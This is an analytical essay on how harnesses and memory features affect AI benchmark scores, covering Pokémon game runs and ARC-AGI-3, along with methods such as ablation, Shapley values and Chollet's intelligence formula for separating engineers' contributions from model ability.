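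Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro soon got nearly twice as far, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a 2025 forum post, concluded that nobody could tell, because the two runs were not directly comparable. Gemini finished the game in May 2025, and Claude finished it a year later. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the aids each model had.

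| Model and game | Aids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Pokémon Blue* | A small map, data on which squares the player could walk on, and helper programs for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | Finished, May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Pokémon Red* | Walkable squares marked on the screen, stored notes and screenshots, and a zoom tool | Finished, May 2026, after about 325 hours |
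| Claude Fable 5, *Pokémon FireRed* | Screen images only | Finished, 2026, in just over 50 hours |

The two times come from an update in a LessWrong discussion, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. It adds that GPT-5.5 needed about an hour longer than Fable on *FireRed* with a harness full of aids, and that an average person takes about 30 hours. *FireRed* is a remake of *Red*, so these times are only roughly comparable.

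Gemini's helper programs contained knowledge of the game, since somebody had to know that it had boulder puzzles. Its 2025 win was therefore weak evidence of what the model could have done alone, although later Gemini runs succeeded with fewer and fewer aids. Claude's harness also kept changing. Its developer gave Opus 4.7 the zoom tool, apparently because earlier versions had failed to find the boulder switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. Opus 4.7 could also press several buttons in one step, which makes its step count hard to compare with earlier ones. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newer harness, so it is unknown how much of the progress came from the model.

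Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that better models will make the harness unimportant, noting that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. Fable's run through one game, *FireRed*, is a counterexample. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* says that earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with helpful tools, while Fable finished it without them.

Even without the aids, the models still had some human help, because they have evidently read the walkthroughs of these games that are all over the internet. The first Gemini run got past one town because the model remembered that the exit was a tree it had to cut down. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, reports that Fable's reasoning in a similar run included parts of the plot before the game had shown them. The models seem to know little about how to solve individual puzzles,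 so they still had to work those out. But the model already had some of the knowledge that engineers once put into the harness, so a less famous game would show more clearly what Fable can do without it.

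## Why did one model score 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

The ARC Prize Foundation released a test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Models may know Pokémon from walkthroughs, but nobody has published a walkthrough of this test's private games. In September the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 of them in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a harness that let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Neither harness gave the model advice about the games, so the gap came from how much it could remember.

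### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only the Core Knowledge that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 also assume.

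The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes several checks on each game. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Automated players make up to a million random moves, and the game fails if they beat any level after the first. Ten members of the public try the game without training, and at least two have to finish it.

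Finishing is not enough for a good score. Each completed level earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of moves that a typical successful person took and $a$ is the number that the system took. If people need 10 moves and the system needs 100, it earns $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1%. With 15 moves it would earn 44%. A cap limits the credit for beating people on any one level. To save money, official runs also stop a model that uses five times as many moves as people, so a model that needed 100 moves here would never finish the level.

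Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and gets no further scores 6/15, or 40%. Later levels also combine ideas from earlier ones, so a system that forgets a rule wastes moves rediscovering it on the levels that carry the most weight.

The foundation divides the games into 25 public ones that show the format, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its annual contest. The paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, with lower scores expected on them. Either way, scores on different sets aren't comparable.

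### Harnesses built for the test

The foundation wanted its official scores to show how a model performs without special preparation for ARC-AGI-3, rather than how clever people had been in building a system for it. That excludes models trained on large numbers of imitation games, harnesses with strategies for this kind of game, and anything that people tuned on the public games and then tested on them. To show how little a score means when the tuning and testing use the same games, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. The harness works like the "big switch", with a list of moves in place of a list of answers.

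Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

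The foundation drew two conclusions. The first was that models could read the grids and send their moves well enough, which follows from the result, since a model that couldn't would not have scored 97.1% on anything. The second was that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games. The evidence for this is mixed, because the harness succeeded on TR87 and failed on another game, and the researchers had worked on neither.

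The Duke result also left it unclear what had helped. People developed the harness by studying ARC-AGI-3 games, which is the kind of preparation the foundation wanted to exclude. But much of the harness simply let the model look up its own past, which would be useful in almost any long task.

### What the official harness discarded

At launch, the best official score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both of which came out later. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* attributed the low figure to the test's demand for "fluid" intelligence, which AI struggles with.

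OpenAI had another explanation. Its engineers were puzzled that a model that had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone did so badly on small puzzle games, and read some of its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness lost information.

Before each reply, the model writes out reasoning that the user does not see. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

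The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 complete pictures, and fewer once its notes took up space. In a long game, it could no longer see the early levels where it had learned the rules.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

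The 38.3% is not far below the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48% from the published records of play. When the foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, it means that some people finished each one, not that an ordinary person would score 100%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores aren't comparable because OpenAI used its own harness and the public games, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the 30.2% from the official harness and the semi-private games. On the semi-private games in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 22 points lower than Opus 5.

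### How ARC Prize came to report two scores

ARC Prize originally allowed no harness for official scores. It told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. It gave the models no tools. Systems with special harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, where people reported their own scores.

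The rule soon began to change. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, included a revised prompt that explicitly invited the model to pass useful context to itself with each move.

OpenAI's July result led to a clearer decision. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He admitted that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

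The paper had already predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own services, as prompting a model to reason step by step had done. ARC Prize cannot see what happens inside those services, so under a strict ban, a company whose service handled memory automatically would have kept the benefit, while one that offered memory as an optional setting would have lost it.

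Since September, ARC Prize has tested models under two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its models. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets them compare companies like for like, and because they believe a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. They define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

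### Astra's results

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does before it replies. All the results are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
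| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores are each the best of six runs, and they come from different levels of effort. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 at low effort. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score, and differences of a point or so may be chance, because ARC Prize runs each configuration once. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. OpenAI's published announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9%.

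In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort thinks privately, and the harness discards that reasoning. If so, a little private reasoning lowered Astra's score only because it was discarded.

The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 (about $342 per game) compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. People received roughly $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for finishing it. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

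With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. To keep track of one game, it invented its own shorthand for the lengths of moving parts and wrote plans in its notes, such as extending one part to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2.

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both models played the same semi-private set of games, but only Astra had the adapter. TNW points out that the valid comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, an eightfold rise. The forum commenter intenex quotes a scorecard note with an estimate that Sol would score around 30% with the adapter's kind of memory. Changing the model therefore added about 55 points in the Standard harness and, by that estimate, about 70 with memory, rather than the 92 implied by the news reports.

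In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It too needed the adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), and 97.72% in ARC Prize's *Results*, presumably with Anthropic's memory features.

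| Model | Standard harness | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points in one column and trails by about 2 in the other, so which model is better at these games depends on the condition. ARC Prize's *Results* page makes it easy to overlook the condition, because it lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column.

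### Other harnesses and the 2026 contest

Other developers got similar gains with their own software. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives a model a Python environment whose contents persist between steps, a saved history, and the ability to start copies of itself to work on parts of a task. The paper reports a rise from 30% to 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

The gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. Karten and colleagues took their baseline scores from published results because their own runs of the companies' harnesses scored lower, and they caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. The 30% also closely matches Claude Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, while Karten and colleagues discuss the companies' results on the public ones, so the scores before and after the gain may come from different sets of games.

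Prime Agent leaves strategy to the model, and most of it is general software. On other long tasks, it usually scored close to the companies' own harnesses. This suggests the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came more from how little the official harness provided than from anything exceptional in Prime Agent. But its prompt for the games came from PRO-LONG, a harness by Duke researchers who had helped the foundation test ARC-AGI-3 before its launch, so Prime Agent did include some preparation for this test.

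Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. According to TNW, a harness from Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level. If those runs used the public games, the engineers could have studied them beforehand, which would make the scores weaker evidence than official ones. They still suggest that a model older than Astra could get close to 100% with enough help.

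The foundation's annual contest permits programs built for the test, but runs them on the fully private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. The same group had won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which moves would change the picture and tried those. The two contests used different games, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The 72.56% measures what a team and its program can achieve together when the team spends months on this kind of game without seeing the actual ones. The foundation tries to keep that combined work out of its official leaderboard.

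### Is memory built-in knowledge?

Retained reasoning does not count as built-in knowledge, because all of it comes from the model's own play and a developer can switch it on without knowing anything about the games. The replay harness, by contrast, consists entirely of moves that people found. A useful way to check for built-in knowledge is to ask whether engineers could have built the component without knowing what the test was. They could have built OpenAI's settings, which also run in ChatGPT and Codex, but not a prompt with tips for exploring ARC-AGI-3 levels.

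The system's memory still came from its engineers. It resembles the tree search in AlphaGo Zero, which contained no Go strategy but greatly affected the program's strength. By Chollet's standard, more general priors are more acceptable, and the ability to retain recent reasoning is about as general as a prior can be.

ARC Prize's human players remembered their guesses from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes the model's thoughts after every move puts it at a disadvantage that no human player had. In this respect, the adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions the human players played under.

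The match is also imperfect in the other direction, because a model with its conversation history can have an exact record of dozens of grids, which few people could recall. ARC Prize also cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, though it can read the notes in the Standard harness. The match is worse when the model can write and run code, since human testers had no such tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

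The 62.7% is still useful because it measures how well the model plays when it must decide what to write down before everything else disappears, a skill people also need when they hand over a job at the end of a shift. A low score in the Standard harness can mean that the model couldn't work out the game, or that it worked out the game but took poor notes. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% looked like a failure to work out the game, but OpenAI's experiment showed that lost information explained a good part of the low score.

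Neither score is enough to tell how the model was prepared. Six months passed between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result, so OpenAI could have trained the model on games that imitate the ones in the test, though there is no evidence that it did. Comparing two harnesses cannot detect such training, because it would raise the score in both. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes such training less effective but does not rule it out.

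### What people concluded from the 99.9%

In July, OpenAI said that benchmarks rarely measure a model by itself and that evaluators should use the settings customers get. In September, it announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and, according to TNW, presented the model as the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

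TNW objected that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This is only partly right. TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the adapter's features, and OpenAI's own products already use them, so many customers get something like the system that ARC Prize tested. The objection is stronger against people who used the 99.9% score to rank Astra above models tested without such features.

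In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had long recommended. He thought the crucial unknown was how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The choice of harness is not relevant to that question, because even the 100% score comes from one family of small games in which every move has a predictable effect. Testing his doubts would require a different kind of task.

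## Can the built-in part of a score be measured and subtracted?

GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 without its memory features. The drop does not give a single figure for the engineers' share of the score, because it was more than twice as large at low reasoning effort as at maximum. Researchers have proposed more careful ways to separate what people put into a system from what the system does with it. Each has some use, but none produces a number that an evaluator could subtract from the score.

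### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how the score changes. The term is usually credited to Allen Newell, who borrowed it from biology for a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every part of those systems, but the total score did not show how much each part contributed.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes two basic designs. In a leave-one-out study, researchers remove a part from the full system and run the test again. In an add-one-in study, they start from a simple baseline and add the parts one by one.

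Suppose a test has 100 questions that need calculation. A set of tools, run by a fixed script without a language model, answers 10 of them. A model without tools answers 20, and the model with the tools answers 90. Removing the tools lowers the score by 70 points and removing the model lowers it by 80, which adds up to 150 points out of a score of 90. This leave-one-out method counts 60 points twice because they require both parts. Adding the parts one at a time, or add-one-in, always gives the right total, but the figure for each part depends on the order. The tools add 10 points if they come first and 70 if they come last.

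Parts that do the same job cause the opposite error. If a calculator and a programming language would each raise a model's score from 20 to 90 on their own, and having both adds nothing further, then removing either one leaves the score at 90. An ablation table that removes one part at a time would make both look worthless, although removing both lowers the score by 70 points.

These interactions also occur inside a trained network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports deleting individual units from a small image classifier. Deleting one unit raised the share of correct answers in one category by 3.14 points, and deleting another raised it by 0.45. Deleting both raised it by 5.16 points, well above the 3.59 points from adding the two separate gains.

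The result of an ablation also depends on whether the system can adapt to the loss. AlphaGo Zero's designers trained it from the beginning without hand-made features. If they had deleted the features from a finished program that used them, it would probably have played very badly, because its network had learned to rely on them. Retraining is affordable for a board game, but removing a subject from a large language model's training text means paying to train another model. Ablation is therefore most practical for the software around the model. Even there, according to the guide, a clean result on one benchmark does not show that the component would help on another.

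### Sharing out the total

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the gains of cooperation, avoids the double counting. It considers every order in which the parts could join the system and averages what each part adds when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(v(C_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(C_i^{\pi})\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, $C_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score of a set of parts. In the example there are only two orders:

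| Order | Added by the tools | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools first | 10 | 80 |
| Model first | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 50 |

The shares of 40 and 50 add up to 90. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, explain that it is the only rule that meets four requirements:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A part that never changes the score gets nothing.
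- Two parts that make the same difference to every combination get equal shares.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each part's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

These requirements sound reasonable, but someone could reject the last one. The Shapley value gives each part half of the 60 points that neither could score alone. Another rule divides those points in proportion to what each part scores alone, so the tools get 10 + 20 = 30 and the model gets 20 + 40 = 60. This rule breaks only the last requirement. Suppose the test has two halves. On the first, the tools alone answer 10 questions, the model alone answers none and together they answer 40. On the second, the tools alone answer none, the model alone answers 20 and together they answer 50. Under the proportional rule, marking each half separately gives the tools 40 points and the model 50, while marking the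 whole test at once gives them 30 and 60. The Shapley value gives 40 and 50 either way. That is a good reason to prefer it, but someone who thinks the stronger part deserves more of the joint gain could accept the inconsistency.

The result also depends on what counts as one part. Suppose the tools are two programs that are useless without each other. If the evaluator treats them as separate parts, there are six orders instead of two. The model's share drops to 40, and the programs get 25 each, or 50 together. The tools, not the model, now have the larger share, although the system and its scores have not changed.

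Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, changed the rule for a different reason. They were comparing algorithms from successive contests and thought that the ordinary Shapley value undervalued early ones that later work had overtaken. Their version allows only the orders in which older algorithms join before newer ones. They give an example with four algorithms and three problems, here called x, y and z:

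| Algorithm | Solves | Score alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Value with older ones first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | x and y | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (2015) | x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 (2015) | y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 (2017) | z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Algorithm 1 is the most useful one to have, but it adds nothing to what people could already solve in 2015. Kotthoff and colleagues prove that their version, like the original, is the only rule that meets its requirements, which are the original four with two adapted to time. So a proof of uniqueness is no reason to choose one version over the other. If the model in the earlier example existed before anyone wrote its tools, their version gives the tools 70 points instead of 40.

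Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated Shapley values for five aids that developers commonly add to agents. Liu tested all 32 combinations of the aids with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, on questions that require looking up several facts and on school mathematics problems. Scores on both tasks run from 0 to 1.

| Aid | Value on look-up questions | Value on mathematics |
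|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Instructions to reason in steps | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Checking its own work | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory of earlier steps | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The tools mattered far more than anything else, and planning hurt on both tests. In an ablation, removing planning from the full agent raised the mathematics score from 0.24 to 0.42, a gain about three times the size of planning's Shapley value. The two figures differ because the ablation measures planning's effect only when the agent has all the other aids, while the Shapley value averages that effect over agents with few or many aids.

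These values depend on the model as well as the aids. Adding self-checking to the tools lowered the small model's score on look-up questions by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-weight model's score by the same amount. Each figure comes from one run on 100 questions. Over ten runs, the small model's loss was smaller, at 0.040, but still statistically significant. The larger model's gain was not checked this way.

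The measured value also depends on the baseline. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran each module on either the model under test or a weak default model, and scored all 16 combinations. A module's value is therefore what the tested model adds over that default, and a better default would lower it.

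The number of combinations also doubles with each new part. Five parts need 32 versions of the system, and 20 parts would need more than a million. For Deep Blue's 8,000 features, researchers could only estimate Shapley values from a sample of the orders in which the features can be added.

### Koza's ratio

In the book *Genetic Programming IV* (2003), John Koza and his co-authors proposed dividing instead of subtracting. Their "artificial-to-intelligence ratio" compares what a method delivers by running automatically with the intelligence people supply when they apply it to a problem. Samuel's checkers program would have a fairly high ratio, and a program that only looks up its author's answers would have a very low one.

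Genetic programming breeds computer programs. *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) gives a small example in which the computer has to find a formula that matches $x^2 + x + 1$ for values of $x$ between −1 and 1. It starts with four random formulas, $x + 1$, $x^2 + 1$, $2$ and $x$, whose errors are 0.67, 1.00, 1.70 and 2.67. Formulas with smaller errors are more likely to survive and exchange pieces. Replacing one $x$ in $x \cdot x + 1$ with $x + 1$ gives $(x + 1) \cdot x + 1$, which equals $x^2 + x + 1$.

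Koza lists what people supply before a run: the variables and constants, the operations, the measure of error, settings such as population size, and a stopping rule. They do not supply the shape of the formula, so the division of labour is clear. For the top half of the ratio, *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that meet at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or competing well against people in a contest.

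However, the 76 results have no common unit, so they can't meaningfully be added up. The list includes both the rediscovery of a type of electrical filter patented in 1917 and a robot-football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones.

The bottom half is no easier to measure. Hours of work are a poor unit because an expert with years of experience may pick the right operations in a minute, while a beginner takes a week to pick the same ones. The computer gets the same help from both. Counting decisions doesn't work either, since one well-chosen measure of error can matter more than a hundred settings.

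The ratio can also rise without any improvement in the method. Koza found that genetic programming's successes had broadly grown in step with the available computing power. If a laboratory repeats a run on a computer a hundred times as fast and gets a better result, the ratio goes up because the result has improved and people have supplied nothing new.

Even without units, the ratio can rank two methods if one performs at least as well with less help. AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo Master without using human games or hand-made features, and the little Go knowledge that its designers say remained was presumably in Master too. AlphaGo Zero therefore has the higher ratio in any sensible units. Most comparisons are less one-sided. Tesauro's backgammon network won more games with hand-made features than without them, and the ratio cannot show whether the seven extra points were worth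 the extra help.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet does have a unit for both halves, which is the bit. In his 2019 paper, he defined the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks as

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much the evaluator values reaching that level. A curriculum $C$ is one possible course of practice, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn gets less credit. The remaining terms are the priors $P$, the experience $E$ and the generalization difficulty $GD$.

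All of these use algorithmic complexity, $H$. $H(s)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $r$ as input. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task.

- The priors are the fraction of $S$ that the system contains before any practice: $P = \bigl(H(S) - H(S \mid \text{system at the start})\bigr)/H(S)$. Irrelevant knowledge counts for almost nothing.
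- The experience adds up, over all steps of practice, the relevant information that is new to the system, again as a fraction of $H(S)$. Repeating a lesson that the system has already absorbed adds nothing.
- Generalization difficulty is the fraction of $S$ that is still missing from two things put together: the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. If that program would also pass the final test, the difficulty is zero.

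Consider two systems that reach the same skill with the same amount of practice, when $S$ is 1,000 bits long. Engineers have built 700 of those bits into system A and only 100 into system B. With $\omega$ and $\theta$ set to 1 and success certain, the calculation might go as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution built in | 700 | 100 |
| New relevant bits from practice | 100 | 100 |
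| Bits still missing | 150 | 600 |
| $P$ | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| $E$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $GD$ | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| $GD/(P + E)$ | 0.19 | 3.00 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two systems equal, but by Chollet's formula B is 16 times as intelligent. A's built-in knowledge counts against it twice, by making the denominator four times as large and the task a quarter as difficult. If a system contained the entire solution from the start, the task's difficulty would be zero and so would the system's score, however well it performed.

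Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no program can compute $H$. If one could, someone could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes $H$ for each and prints the first one whose $H$ is above a million bits. That program might be only 10,000 bits long, but by the definition of $H$, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction.

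Priors and experience are also hard to estimate. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but each of these quantities is a difference between two complexities, and upper limits on two numbers don't determine the difference between them. The formula also requires the shortest program that solves the task, which nobody knows for chess or translation.

For a language model, it is also unclear when to start counting experience. If the system is the training procedure, it starts with few priors and gets an enormous amount of experience. If the system is the finished model facing a new puzzle, nearly all of that experience counts as priors. Chollet's definitions allow either reading, and the puzzle's difficulty depends on which one is used.

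Chollet did not expect anyone to calculate the formula directly. He wrote that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, by how much experience each needed to reach the same level of skill. He wanted the formula to change what researchers look for, and to some extent it has.

ARC-AGI-3 follows the recommendation by counting moves. Moves are easy to count for both people and machines, but they only roughly measure experience. A move that reveals nothing lowers the test score as much as any other move, even though it adds no experience in the formula. The count also doesn't measure priors, and a model that has practised on a million similar games may need very few moves.

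ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run beside the score, which exposes systems that succeed by trying an enormous number of answers. The cost is a proxy for computation, which Chollet mentioned as another kind of efficiency that the formula leaves out. But it covers only the test. NVARC's $0.20 per puzzle in the 2025 contest did not include the cost of using the large models that had written its practice puzzles.

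### Reporting the costs

Another approach is to list everything that went into the result instead of giving a single figure. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, include data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware and development time. They point out that different people supply these resources at different stages of a system's life. Engineers who tune a program spend their time once, for example, while a user who has to check its answers spends time on every case.

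They suggest judging an advance by whether it expands the Pareto surface, which is the set of systems that no other system beats on every count. Suppose system X scores 90 and took ten months of expert work, Y scores 85 and took one month, and Z scores 80 and took five months. Y beats Z on both counts, so Z is off the surface. X and Y are both on it because X scored higher and Y took less work. A new system that scores 90 after three months would be an advance, even though it doesn't raise the top score. This method doesn't require deciding how many points a month of work is worth, so it cannot rank X against Y.

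Computing is the easiest cost to report. *Green AI* (2019) treats the cost of a result as roughly the product of the cost of processing one example, the number of training examples and the number of experiments. The paper describes research that relies on massive computation as "buying" stronger results, and puts the cost of running the best version of AlphaGo at more than $1,000 an hour. The paper's cost formula leaves out the time people spend designing experiments and deciding which to run.

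Human effort still seems to be missing from the usual reports. The checklist by Dodge and colleagues asks for the number of trials and the hardware, and ARC Prize asks for dollars per task. Neither asks how many hours experts spent on prompts, training tasks or tools. Even an economist who wants only a company-wide total has trouble finding it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the growth of research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending:

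$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E + S_K\,g_K$$

The inputs are human researchers ($L$), computing for experiments ($E$) and computing for AI models that assist the research ($K$). Each $S$ is a share of spending and each $g$ is a growth rate. If researchers account for 30% of spending and their number grows by 50% a year, they contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the total. The paper recommends that companies publish staff numbers by seniority and separate researchers from other employees, because total headcount does not show how many people do research.

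Wages give human work a unit, but they measure what an hour of work costs, not how much knowledge about a test went into a system during that hour. An engineer might spend a month on a general tool for running code and an afternoon on a rule that solves half the test. The tool would cost far more, but an evaluator needs to know about the rule. A list of what people supplied, like the one for AlphaGo Zero, is therefore more useful than a total cost, because readers can judge how specific each item is.

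### Ability profiles

A user may care more about what a system will do next than about who supplied its abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to predict this from the demands each question makes. It uses 18 scales with written rubrics, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these scales and had the language model GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Comparing a model's successes with these ratings gives its ability profile, which shows how demanding a question it can usually handle on each scale.

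Suppose a model answers 95% of questions at level 2 for quantitative reasoning, 70% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. On a benchmark with 40% of its questions at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, the model scores 38 + 28 + 4 = 70%. That average would mislead both an accountant whose questions are nearly all at level 4, who should expect about 20%, and one whose questions are at level 2, who should expect 95%. Real questions make several demands at once, so the method trains a separate program to predict success from all the ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers report high predictive power on new questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data.

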